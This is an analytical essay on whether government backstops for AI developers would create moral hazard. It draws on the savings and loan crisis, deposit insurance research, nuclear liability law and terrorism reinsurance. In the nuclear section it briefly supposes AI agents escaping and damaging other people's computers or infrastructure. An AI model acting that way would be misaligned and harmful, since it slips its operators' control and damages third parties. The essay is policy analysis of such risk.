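### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loans were a kind of bank that lent out people's savings as home mortgages, mostly at fixed interest rates. In 1980 about 4,000 of them were federally insured, with $604 billion in assets. When interest rates shot up, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* (1997), they lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Moral hazard had little to do with these first losses, which came from financing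 home ownership, as Congress had set the industry up to do.

By the end of 1982, 415 savings and loans with $220 billion in combined assets owed more than they owned, not counting intangible assets. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), had $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration firmly opposed spending cash on the problem, and many officials thought the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates came down.

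So the regulator let insolvent savings and loans keep operating, a policy known as forbearance. It cut their required net worth from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent. It also let them spread losses on mortgage sales over ten years and list the unrecognized part as an asset. A rule meant for young firms allowed owners to start a savings and loan with $2 million of their own money and grow it to $1.3 billion in assets within a year. By 1985 more than 700 insolvent firms were open.

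| End of year | Insolvent savings and loans still open | Their assets ($ billion) | FSLIC reserves ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 1982 | 415 | 220.0 | 6.3 |
| 1984 | 695 | 360.2 | 5.6 |
| 1986 | 672 | 343.1 | −6.3 |
| 1988 | 508 | 297.3 | −75.0 |

Congress meanwhile made it easier for savings and loans to take risks. In 1980 it raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and let them lend more to property developers. In 1982 it removed the limit on how much of a project's value they could lend. Some states went further, and California let the firms it chartered invest without limit in real estate. The industry's assets grew by 56 percent between 1982 and 1985, more than twice as fast as those of other banks, and mortgage loans fell from 78 percent of its assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986. Savings and loans bought into casinos, ski resorts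 and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks high-risk development loans were probably the main cause of the failures after 1982.

These loans could look profitable long before the borrower had repaid anything. A developer might ask to borrow $1 million for two years at 12 percent interest with a $40,000 fee. The savings and loan would lend $1.28 million and pay itself the $240,000 of interest and the fee out of the loan. It could book the fee as income at once. Among the fastest-growing firms, such fees made up nearly all net income in 1983 and 1984. A firm could also hide failing loans by making new ones.

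Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, largely by paying about one percentage point more than commercial banks for large deposits. It failed in March 1984. Some firms raised deposits through brokers, who moved money in bulk to institutions that wanted to grow. *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform* (1987) argued that the insurers' hidden losses already far exceeded their resources, and that only the public's faith that politicians would stand behind the insurers held the system together. FSLIC, which insured savings and loans, was insolvent by then, so depositors were really relying on the Treasury, though Congress had not yet voted the money.

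Well-run banks also suffered. By 1987 insolvent firms in Texas were bidding so hard for deposits that every bank in the state had to pay depositors about half a percentage point more than banks elsewhere did. Lenders competing for the same real estate developers copied the savings and loans' lax terms, and the overbuilding that followed hurt cautious lenders when property prices fell. The previous section's model of a single AI developer leaves out this effect. If a backstop kept a reckless AI developer in business, its careful rivals might have to lower their own standards to keep up.

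Congress finally provided substantial funding in 1989. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000), counted 1,043 failed institutions with $519 billion in assets between 1986 and 1995. The failures cost $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the industry paid $29.1 billion. Curry and Shibut excluded interest on the government's borrowing, reasoning that the price of a house doesn't include mortgage interest. Ely, in *Savings and Loan Crisis*, also puts the cost to taxpayers at $124 billion as of the end of 2004.

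The final cost was about six times the estimated cost of closing the insolvent firms in early 1983. Gambling does not account for all of the difference. Falling oil prices severely damaged the Texas economy, and the later failures included firms that were solvent in 1983 or did not yet exist. Fraud also played a part, though the FDIC says it was not pervasive at most savings and loans.

Insurance also cannot be the whole explanation, because mutual savings banks had it too. They had also made the mistake of funding long mortgages with short deposits, but their insurer was the FDIC, which had money to close the worst of them and kept the others "on a tight leash". Some failed, at a small fraction of what the savings and loan failures cost. This is the FDIC's own assessment, but the national commission also judged its forbearance more successful than that of the savings and loan regulators,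 partly because it restricted growth and relied less on accounting gimmicks. Savings and loan examiners earned about $25,000 on average in 1984, against roughly $31,000 to $38,000 at the three federal bank agencies, and the industry regularly hired the good ones away.

Hanc cites a 1992 study of savings institutions that failed between 1985 and 1991, which found that most of those that had chosen rapid growth and unusual investments began with plenty of capital. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which owners take large risks once their firms are insolvent. Some of the firms may have been weaker than they looked, given the accounting rules of the time. But the finding also fits the table above, in which the healthy bank gains 4.2 from extra risk and the insolvent one gains 3.6. Closing insolvent firms quickly would have stopped only some of the risk-taking.

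### Why nothing much went wrong for forty years

The flat premium dates from the 1930s, yet few American banks failed between then and the 1980s. If insurance encourages risk, something else must have kept banks from taking more of it during those decades.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that charter value, the value of the future profits from a bank license, had discouraged insured banks from taking risks. Regulators had kept this value high by restricting new banks, branches and the interest that banks could pay. Competition then eroded those profits, so owners had less to lose if their banks failed.

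In Merton's model, raising the volatility of the bank with assets of 110 from 5 to 20 percent raises its chance of failing within the year from 3 to about 35 percent and adds 4.2 to the value of its guarantee. If its charter is worth 20, the higher chance of failure has an expected cost to the owners of about 6.5, so they stay cautious. If competition cuts the charter's value to 5, that cost falls to 1.6 and the owners gain from taking the extra risk, even though the insurance hasn't changed. A charter does far less to restrain the bank with assets of 100, which will fail about half the time whatever it does. Extra risk adds 6.0 to the value of its guarantee, while the expected loss on a charter worth 20 rises by only 0.6.

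In a 1988 working paper, Keeley tested the argument on 85 large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 1970 and 1986. Banks with more valuable charters held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that those depositors thought the banks were safer. Later tests of the link between charter value and risk have given mixed results. Still, the argument explains both the quiet decades and the trouble that followed, which insurance alone can't explain.

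It also suggests which AI developers a backstop would tempt most. A leading developer with enormous expected profits resembles the bank with the valuable charter. A developer that is running out of money and falling behind resembles the insolvent savings and loan, and might be the most willing to release a model early.

### What the studies found

Researchers have used the early American state funds to try to separate the effect of deposit insurance from other causes of bank failure. Between 1908 and 1917, eight states passed laws guaranteeing deposits, and all eight funds collapsed in the 1920s. Texas was the only state where depositors had no uninsured losses. Farm prices had also collapsed, though, and many of the banks, which were mostly rural, would have failed anyway. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt list two 1994 papers, both co-authored by David Wheelock, that found no increase in bank failures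 from deposit insurance.

Wheelock and Paul Wilson found otherwise a year later when they followed individual state-chartered banks in Kansas from 1910 to 1928. Kansas let banks choose whether to join its fund, and the members were more likely to fail. Moral hazard could explain this, but so could adverse selection, if riskier banks were more likely to join. In 2019, Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski partly avoided this problem by comparing state-chartered banks, which were covered by state insurance laws, with the national banks competing with them, which were not. Depositors kept penalizing weak banks that had no insurance but stopped penalizing insured ones, which then took more risk. This is better evidence of moral hazard because it shows the mechanism as well as the result.

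The best-known international study is by Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2002), who compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. Governments often introduce insurance because their banks are already in trouble, which makes insurance look worse than it is in a simple comparison. To address this, they used the adoption of insurance by neighboring countries, which may push a government to follow but shouldn't affect its banks directly. They found that explicit insurance made a banking crisis more likely, and estimated that countries that insured deposits up to four times GDP per person were five times as likely to have a crisis as countries with a limit below GDP per person. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, since crises are rare and countries with generous insurance differ in many other ways.

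Studies of a single rule change allow cleaner comparisons. In October 2008 Congress raised the US deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000. This insured a large amount of previously uninsured money at some banks and very little at others. Lambert and colleagues (2017) compared the two groups and found that the more affected banks put more into risky commercial property loans. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that credit unions, which are cooperatives with no profit-seeking shareholders, made more unsecured loans after the change and had more trouble getting them repaid. After Bolivia adopted deposit insurance, its banks became more likely to make risky loans and didn't charge borrowers more for the extra risk.

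In Germany, a lawsuit led to the removal of government guarantees for savings banks in 2001, and the banks responded by cutting off credit to their riskiest borrowers. This is perhaps the most persuasive evidence that guarantees encourage risk-taking. Bank risk and insurance coverage often rise together in bad times without one causing the other, but it is hard to think of another reason why the banks would have become more cautious just as they lost their guarantees.

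Other studies found no such effect, or the opposite. Karels and McClatchey (1999) found no evidence that American credit unions took more risk after they got insurance. In Canada, the risks particular to each bank rose after the country adopted insurance, but overall risk fell. Calomiris and Chen (2022) found that more generous insurance went with more lending, but found no conclusive evidence of more frequent or severe crises. Gropp and Vesala (2004) found that European banks took less risk after their governments introduced explicit insurance. They argued that depositors and lenders had previously expected the state to rescue everybody, and that a written promise with a limit made it believable that some of them would lose money. Insurance adds less moral hazard where people already expect a rescue, and may even reduce it.

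### Good times, bad times and supervision

Separating ordinary years from crises helps explain the conflicting results. Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014) found that before the 2008 crisis, countries with more generous insurance had riskier banks and more fragile banking systems. During the crisis, the same countries had safer banks and more stable systems because depositors kept their money in the banks. Over the whole period, the harm outweighed the benefit. The balance would presumably shift in a sample with more crisis years. However, Ngalawa and colleagues (2016), who tried to distinguish panics from insolvency, also found that moral hazard outweighed the gain in stability.

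The effect of deposit insurance also depends on supervision. Anginer and colleagues scored countries on whether supervisors had the power to step in, for instance by replacing a bank's managers, and found that insurance did less damage where supervisors had more power. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache had already found a weaker effect in countries with better regulation and stronger legal systems. These comparisons can't show which power mattered most, since countries with good supervisors also tend to have good courts and reliable accounts. They are consistent with the contrast between the mutual savings banks and the savings and loans.

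Anginer and Demirgüç-Kunt conclude in their review that insurance can bring stability without much distortion if governments limit coverage and supervise banks well. Demirgüç-Kunt co-wrote several of the studies on which the review relies, so it doesn't add much independent confirmation. But other researchers carried out the Kansas, Bolivian, German and American studies using different methods, and their results mostly agree. There is strong evidence that generous, badly supervised insurance makes banks take more risk in ordinary years, but the evidence on how much more is poor and gives no percentage that could be applied to another industry.

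Deposit insurance is harder to blame for the bank failures of 2023, because the depositors were largely uninsured. Silicon Valley Bank was the sixteenth largest bank in the United States, and most of its customers were companies with balances far above the $250,000 limit. It had bought long-term fixed-rate bonds and done little to protect itself against rising interest rates, much as the savings and loans had done with mortgages. Its customers stayed until March 2023 and then ran, and the bank failed within two days. Under the theory of market discipline, they should have noticed the risk earlier and either demanded better terms or left gradually.

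Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt argue that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors revealed its problems rather than caused them, and that regulators should have acted earlier. They oppose unlimited insurance because it would leave only supervisors with a reason to monitor banks. That is reasonable, but Silicon Valley Bank is poor evidence that uninsured depositors monitor banks well. Koont, Santos and Zingales (2023) found that depositors at highly digital banks react more strongly to interest rates and risk even if they are insured, which suggests that insurance may also be getting worse at stopping runs.

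When Silicon Valley Bank failed, followed soon afterwards by Signature Bank, regulators repaid all the depositors of both banks, including those with balances above the insurance limit. Nobody had promised to cover the money above the limit or charged a premium for it, and large depositors at other banks now have less reason to ask what their bank is doing with their money.

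## Government backstops, written and unwritten

AI developers, their lenders and their customers may expect to be rescued, as Silicon Valley Bank's large depositors were. Economists call this expectation an implicit guarantee. Trout calls the carelessness it encourages "charity hazard", a term from research on natural disasters.

### Why developers may not believe a refusal

A government can sincerely intend to refuse help and still end up paying. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated the problem in 1977 with a flood plain. The government wants nobody to live there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defenses. But once enough people have built houses, defending them costs less than losing them, so the government pays. Builders expect this and ignore the announcement.

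An AI developer whose models run in hospitals and banks could end up owing more than it can pay. If its collapse would cost the economy $300 billion and a rescue would cost $100 billion, the rescue would be the cheaper choice at that point, even if the Treasury had ruled it out a year earlier. Trout and colleagues conclude that no government can credibly promise in advance not to rescue such a developer.

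Trout sets two conditions for charity hazard among AI developers. First, the accident must be large enough to force the government into an emergency response. Trout thinks this condition holds until experts can rule out more of the worst risks, such as agents bringing down critical infrastructure. Second, the government must consider the industry important enough to the economy or national security to prop up. Trout judged in 2025 that this was becoming more likely, because administrations of both parties had come to see AI that way. The stock market adds to the pressure to prop up the industry, since Trout and colleagues report that the top AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared.

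Even in a vital industry, however, some companies may not need saving. If several labs have similar models, the government could let the liable one fail while a rival took over its customers and staff. The implicit guarantee is strongest for a developer that no rival could quickly replace.

Within two weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress rescued the airlines, though nobody had promised them help. It gave them $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage, and set up a fund for the victims. But the public saw the airlines as victims too, and a lab whose own agents had caused a disaster would get much less sympathy.

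Trout also looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, where one company was clearly at fault, and found that federal charity was quite limited. The companies relied on the government's emergency services and funds at the time, even if they repaid the money later. But BP could afford its bill, so the spill is weak evidence of how the government would treat a developer that can't.

Trout acknowledges that an accident may bring a backlash instead of a bailout. Regulators and the public turned against the American nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and Japan shut nearly all its reactors for years after Fukushima in 2011. A developer that expected a backlash would not feel insured. Japan had both a backlash and a bailout, though Trout considers the two mutually exclusive to some extent. While its reactors stood idle, the government financed the compensation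 that the plant's owner, Tepco, owed to victims, and in 2012 it took a majority stake to prevent the company's collapse. Tepco's shareholders still lost most of their money, so owners who expect that kind of rescue have almost as much reason to be careful as owners who expect none.

Treasury Secretary Bessent's refusal of a "liability shield" therefore keeps developers cautious only to the extent that they believe it would survive both a catastrophe and a change of government. Some refusals do work, as the German savings banks showed, but a lawsuit had forced the government to refuse in that case, and no court is forcing the US Treasury to do so.

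Some people conclude that the government should write the backstop down, because it will pay anyway and might as well charge for it. This improves matters only if the written terms are stricter than the rescue people already expect. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, the developer with $50 billion ran a 2 percent yearly risk of the accident with no backstop and a 4 percent risk with a free backstop above $25 billion. If it instead sees an even chance that the government will pay everything above $25 billion, it expects to lose $37.5 billion on average if the accident happens, and its best plan carries a yearly risk of about 2.7 percent. Writing down the same free rescue would make it certain and raise the risk to 4 percent. One candidate for a stricter backstop is the indemnity with risk-priced fees that Trout proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024).

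A written limit on government support may not stop people from expecting more. American regulators exceeded theirs when Silicon Valley Bank failed, whereas European banks seem to have believed their governments' written limits. The difference may be whether anyone has yet seen the government exceed its limit.

### The nuclear law, layer by layer

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 let American utilities build nuclear plants when private insurers would cover only a small part of what a meltdown might cost. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. People who want a federal backstop for AI cite it more than any other law and often describe its top layer incorrectly.

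The first layer is ordinary liability insurance. Each large plant must carry $500 million of cover, which it buys from American Nuclear Insurers, the only insurance pool that writes such policies. The limit applies to a site for the life of the policy and does not reset after an accident.

If claims exceed that sum or seem likely to, the second layer begins and every reactor operator in the country owes money. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, the maximum is about $158 million per reactor, and 95 reactors are in the scheme. One of them, at San Onofre in California, no longer operates. A court can add a surcharge of up to 5 percent if the money seems likely to run out. Once payments pass 15 percent of the funds, a federal district court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.

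The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the first two layers at a combined $15.5 billion. With the surcharge, the total is about $16.3 billion.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | American Nuclear Insurers | 0.5 |
| Charge on every reactor after an accident | All operators, including the one at fault | 15.0 |
| Surcharge of up to 5 percent | All operators | 0.75 |
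| Anything more | Victims, unless Congress votes money | No fixed amount |

Older sources give lower totals. Trout and colleagues, for example, put the second layer at about $13 billion, which was roughly right before the NRC's latest increases. According to the American Nuclear Society, the required insurance rose from $450 million to $500 million after an NRC announcement in October 2023.

Above the second layer there is no fund and no federal insurance policy. The law caps the operators' liability at the total in the table, and Congress has committed itself only to decide whether victims need further relief. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the payer of the third layer, and CSIS describes it as standing behind the first two. Those descriptions were accurate in 1957, when the government promised $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance. In 1975 Congress began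 to replace that promise with the charges on operators. The NRC still indemnifies small reactors, below 100 megawatts, for up to $500 million. For large plants, the top layer is now a liability cap plus an unwritten expectation of help.

Losses could far exceed the cap. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) cites a federal exercise in which insurers estimated the losses from an attack on nuclear plants that released a lot of radioactive material. The total was more than $240 billion, about fifteen times what the first two layers could pay. Not all of that would be liability, but victims of such a release would clearly depend on Congress.

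### Does the nuclear backstop make plants less safe?

The Price-Anderson Act greatly reduces what an operator pays for harm to other people. An operator that causes a $100 billion accident owes at most about $166 million per reactor, or $3.3 billion if it has 20 reactors, plus any increase in its later insurance premiums. Operators that had no part in the accident face the same cap per reactor. The second premise of the moral hazard objection, that a backstop reduces the harm a developer bears, therefore holds here.

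Operators lose much more than liability payments in an accident, though. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the cleanup cost about $1 billion and the owner lost a nearly new reactor. The act covered neither the cleanup nor the reactor. The NRC can also close a plant. An operator therefore has strong reasons to avoid a meltdown even if it never expects to pay for the harm to its neighbors. An AI developer has weaker reasons of this kind to be careful, because agents that escape and damage other people's computers may leave its own models and data centers intact.

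Nobody has measured the act's effect on safety directly, because it covers every large American reactor, leaving no comparison group. The Three Mile Island accident happened even though private insurers covered the plant and the law made operators share each other's losses. Trout grants that skeptics of insurance have a point, though nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without insurance.

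The nearest evidence comes from a 2014 study by the economist Catherine Hausman of reactors that regulated utilities had sold to independent power companies, which kept the profits from running them. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures, although critics had feared that the new owners would cut corners. A plant earns nothing while it is shut, so its owner has a reason to prevent even minor incidents. Hausman did not study liability, but the result fits the view that nuclear operators take care mostly for reasons that the Price-Anderson Act does not affect.

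Economists have spent more effort estimating the subsidy, which is the money operators save by not having to insure against the full harm. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell made the first estimate in 1990 by extrapolating from the premiums operators paid for the existing layers of insurance to the price of unlimited cover. They arrived at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million after Congress increased the operators' share in 1988. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected a mistake in the calculation and got a much smaller figure. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant.

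The highest of these figures is a hundred times the lowest. Some of the difference reflects changes in the law, but much of it comes from assumptions about the chance of accidents that have never happened in the United States. An estimate for AI would rest on even less data.

Others argue that the Price-Anderson Act isn't a subsidy. Operators pay for the first layer of coverage and are liable for the second, and taxpayers have never paid victims of an accident at a commercial reactor. Trout and colleagues add that the system has brought the government a modest net income, and they contrast it with terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy. The NRC recommended renewing the act in its 2021 report to Congress, though experts at American Nuclear Insurers, which profits from the arrangement, contributed to the report.

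The absence of payments is weak evidence, because a guarantee has value to the company that holds it even in years without a disaster, as Merton showed for banks. A better argument is that the cap only puts in writing the limit that bankruptcy would impose anyway, since few operators could pay $100 billion. This argument works for a small utility with one reactor but is less convincing for a large company that could pay far more than its $3.3 billion share.

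Even a perfect estimate of the subsidy would not measure how careless it makes operators. Cheaper cover encourages companies to build more plants, but it makes each plant less safe only if the owner would otherwise have spent more on safety to protect assets that the cap now shields. In exchange for the cap, the law requires operators to give up most of their legal defenses after a serious release, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

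### Free reinsurance against terrorism

Before September 11, insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies and charged little or nothing for it, but afterwards they excluded it. Many loans required terrorism cover that borrowers could no longer buy, and Trout and colleagues report that major construction projects stopped. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which made the Treasury a reinsurer.

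The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers. After an attack, the Treasury secretary decides whether to certify it as terrorism under the act. If the attack is certified and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million, the Treasury pays 80 percent of each insurer's losses above a deductible, until total losses reach $100 billion. The deductible is 20 percent of the premiums the insurer earned the year before on the relevant kinds of policy.

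Insurers pay nothing in advance for this federal backstop. If the industry's own share of the losses stays below a set threshold, the Treasury must recoup money afterwards through surcharges on commercial insurance policies across the country, collecting $1.40 for every dollar it must recoup. Carpenter and colleagues think the deductible and the surcharges give insurers enough of a stake to price the risk properly. But the surcharges can't add much to that stake, because they fall equally on the customers of reckless and prudent insurers.

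CSIS, citing Trout and colleagues, tells Congress that this design has generated moral hazard. The evidence is a 2011 study by Michel-Kerjan and Raschky. *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* uses data on policies held by hundreds of American companies to compare how widely insurers spread their risks in terrorism insurance and in ordinary property insurance, where the government plays no part. Insurers were much less diversified in terrorism insurance, and worries about having enough cash on hand had less influence on how much of it they sold than on how much property insurance they sold.

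An example shows why free reinsurance might have this effect. An insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums has a deductible of $200 million. It can insure ten buildings worth $200 million each, either in ten cities or all on one street. Suppose each location has a 1 percent annual chance of a devastating attack. The total expected loss is $20 million a year either way, but a prudent insurer would normally choose the ten cities, because no single attack could then cost it $2 billion.

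If an attack on one of the ten cities destroys one building, the insurer pays the whole $200 million under the act because the loss falls within its deductible. Its expected cost is $20 million a year. An attack on the single street destroys all ten buildings. The insurer pays the $200 million deductible and 20 percent of the other $1.8 billion, a total of $560 million, and the Treasury pays $1.44 billion. The insurer's expected cost is $5.6 million a year, so the act makes the prudent choice of insuring buildings in ten cities more than three times as expensive as the reckless choice of insuring a single street.

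Michel-Kerjan and Raschky call their finding "tentative evidence for moral hazard". Companies in a few big cities may want more terrorism cover than companies elsewhere, which could explain some of the concentration, although the data covered demand as well as supply. They also studied insurers, and did not find that building owners guarded their buildings less carefully. Owners have little control over terrorists anyway.

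The cover may also have been too cheap. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell (2006) found that the average American company paid less than half what German companies paid for roughly comparable cover under Germany's national scheme, even though many people considered the United States the more likely target. They asked whether the American market was drastically underpriced. Free reinsurance would help explain the price gap, but so would a difference in how the two countries' insurers judged the risk.

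An insurer with thousands of customers who all use the same AI model is in a similar position to one that insures ten buildings on one street. Because so few companies supply the models, insurers will find this concentration hard to avoid even if they want to. Free federal reinsurance would remove much of their reason to try and weaken their interest in inspecting developers. The terrorism study suggests that moral hazard could enter through the insurers, though it can't show how an AI developer would behave.

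The terrorism program has given the government valuable information. Every year since 2016, the Treasury has sent insurers a detailed attack scenario and asked them to estimate what it would cost them and the government. Participation has been mandatory since 2017, except for the smallest insurers. The 2026 scenario combined a hijacked cargo plane hitting data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues propose the same exercise for AI catastrophes. The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and the government could copy this part of it without promising a bailout.

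### Three plans for AI

CSIS made the most detailed recent argument for a federal layer in September 2026. It proposes a structure like the nuclear one, in which developers or their insurers bear the first losses, the industry pays the next part through charges after an accident, and federal money comes last. CSIS says federal money should add to industry capital, not replace it, so that companies keep a stake in preventing accidents. It also wants Congress to wait for better data on losses before setting the amounts.

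CSIS suggests that the first layer might be about $500 million and the industry pool in the low tens of billions, citing the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues for both numbers. In that report, however, the $500 million and a $13 billion pool describe nuclear power. Nobody has worked out the right numbers for AI, and there is no reason to think they match those for reactors.

CSIS also calls the first layer a private retention, but under the nuclear law it is an insurance policy, for which the operator pays a premium and the insurer pays the claim. A $500 million policy would give a developer less reason to be careful than a $500 million retention, which the developer would pay itself, unless the insurer monitored the developer closely.

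The hardest part of the CSIS plan is deciding when federal payments begin. The roughly one hundred reactors are at known sites, and a nuclear accident happens in one place. A faulty AI model could cause thousands of separate losses at companies with no common regulator. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance the kind of model failure that counts, the total losses required, and the official who certifies the event. It cites the dispute over NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether the attack was an act of war that its policies excluded, with about $1.4 billion at stake. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

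A government backstop can change how a developer behaves long before any accident. Even if it never pays out, it may have let developers skip testing without causing an accident. CSIS overlooks this moral hazard when it argues that, if private insurance turns out to be enough, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. Its plan is also vague about what the state gets in return. CSIS recommends an incident database and licensed bodies to check AI systems, but as separate proposals that governments could adopt one at a time, so Congress could adopt the backstop without them.

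Trout and colleagues are clearer about what the government would get in return for a backstop. In their "coverage tower", the government would absorb only losses that exceed private insurance, the developers' mutual and any catastrophe bonds. In exchange, it could demand security measures and transparency and charge premiums, which might pay for programs to manage disruption caused by AI. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of how far a model would help someone build a weapon, which no private tester could produce. They want strict liability for certain catastrophes, so that insurers concentrate on preventing accidents instead of winning lawsuits. But they call their discussion preliminary and the tower's proportions illustrative, and they don't define the event that would trigger federal payments.

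The third plan, which is older, comes from Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025). It combines compulsory private liability insurance for developers of the most advanced models, an industry-run pool, and federal reinsurance for the rarest and worst events. Safety practices would become conditions of cover, and the government could tighten eligibility rules as the technology changed. Stetler presents this as an alternative to licensing and detailed regulation. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (*Georgia State University Law Review*) also takes the nuclear law as its model.

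Unlike the nuclear pool, Stetler's would absorb recurring losses that are not catastrophic. Developers can usually pay for those themselves, so they already have good reason to prevent them, and sharing them would weaken that reason without helping victims much. Catastrophic losses, which developers can't pay for, would go to the federal layer with less industry money to absorb them first. Stetler also cites federal support for flood insurance as a precedent, but the National Flood Insurance Program charged many homeowners less than their risk warranted, and in 2017 Congress canceled $16 billion of the program's debt to the Treasury.

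| Scheme | Pays first | Pays next | What releases federal money | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (large reactors) | Insurer, $0.5 billion | All operators, about $15 billion | A new vote in Congress | Waived legal defenses |
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | Each insurer's deductible | Treasury 80 percent, insurer 20 percent | Certification by the Treasury secretary and losses above $200 million | Surcharges afterwards, yearly loss estimates |
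| CSIS plan | Developer or insurer, perhaps $0.5 billion | Industry pool, perhaps tens of billions | A certified model failure above a set loss | Little beyond the industry's own stake |
| Trout and colleagues | Private insurers | Developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds | Losses above the private layers | Premiums, security and transparency rules |
| Stetler | Compulsory private insurance | Industry pool for recurring losses | A rare catastrophe | Safety conditions for cover |

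Several of the people behind these plans would gain from them. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, and the July report's other contributors include staff at QBE, Generali and Aon, which sell or arrange insurance and would do more business if the state took the largest losses. Contributors from OpenAI and Anthropic work for companies that a backstop would protect. CSIS does not sell insurance, but its sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, developed the idea of the licensed checking bodies that CSIS recommends. A Fathom employee also contributed to the July report. The agreement between CSIS and the insurers on a layered backstop is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

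All three plans would also have to settle whether the developer at fault keeps its own assets when the other layers pay. Suppose five equal labs share a $20 billion pool and the government pays everything above it. The lab that caused the $500 billion accident would owe only its $4 billion share. In the worked example, that would raise the yearly risk to 4 percent, from 2 percent for a developer that could pay $50 billion and from 0.25 percent for one that could pay $400 billion. Lost customers and angry regulators would make the real difference smaller, but a retention of $500 million would hardly affect it, because that is an eighth of 1 percent of what the richer developer could pay.

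The law could instead make the developer at fault pay until it had nothing left, and only then call on the pool and the state. In the example, both developers would be as careful as they are with no backstop, and victims would still get their money. But the developer's investors and lenders would lose their money, so the scheme would do little to help AI companies raise funds, which is the help nuclear utilities wanted from Congress in 1957.

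## Pools in which developers insure one another

A developer in an industry pool can free-ride, since its rivals pay for part of its carelessness. But it also loses money when a rival has an accident, so it has a reason to watch its rivals and press them to be careful.

Free-riding is worst when members simply split every loss. Each member may then have too little at stake to spend anything on safety, as in the previous section's five-lab pool.

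### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes a pool designed to avoid moral hazard. If a developer of the most advanced models causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other developers would have to pay the rest. The structure comes from state guaranty funds, through which American insurers pay the claims of insurers that fail. Riskier developers would owe a larger share of the unpaid damages. That share might depend on a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue, much as the FDIC combines several measures of risk to decide what a bank pays for deposit insurance.

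Shared liability would give developers new reasons to cooperate. A lab now earns little by sharing its safety research, but under Friedman's rule it would save money whenever a rival used that research and avoided an accident. Developers might also agree to outside audits or form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals, although they compete with one another.

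Friedman's main safeguard against free-riding is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals owe nothing until the developer at fault has paid all it can. Suppose that five labs like the $50 billion developer in the worked example join such a pool. Each runs a 2 percent yearly risk of a $500 billion accident and owes up to $25 billion toward each rival's accident. Friedman's essay does not include this cap. Without it, each of the four rivals would owe $112.5 billion, and a single accident would bankrupt all five labs. With it, the developer at fault pays $50 billion, its rivals pay a total of $100 billion, and the victims do not recover the remaining $350 billion.

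The threshold works as Friedman intends, because the developer at fault loses its whole $50 billion with or without the pool, so membership gives it no reason to take more or less care. But each lab now expects to pay $2 billion a year for its rivals' accidents, since each of its four rivals has a 2 percent annual risk of an accident that would cost the lab $25 billion. That expected cost would fall to $0.2 billion if the rivals cut their risk to 0.2 percent, the level a developer would choose if it had to pay for all the harm it caused.

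| Five equal developers (amounts in $ billion a year, per developer) | Care | Risk of accident | Expected payments for rivals | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 0.7 | 2% | 0 | 1.7 |
| Pool, each developer acts alone | 0.7 | 2% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Pool, developers agree on the cheapest plan for themselves | 1.8 | 0.67% | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Pool, developers agree to act as if they paid for everything | 3.0 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 3.3 |

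Each developer's total cost is the sum of its spending on care, its expected loss from its own accidents and its expected payments for rivals' accidents. An agreement to spend $1.8 billion each on care would save every member about $0.9 billion a year and cut the risk by two-thirds. The members would have no reason to spend more, because together they bear only $150 billion of the loss from a $500 billion accident.

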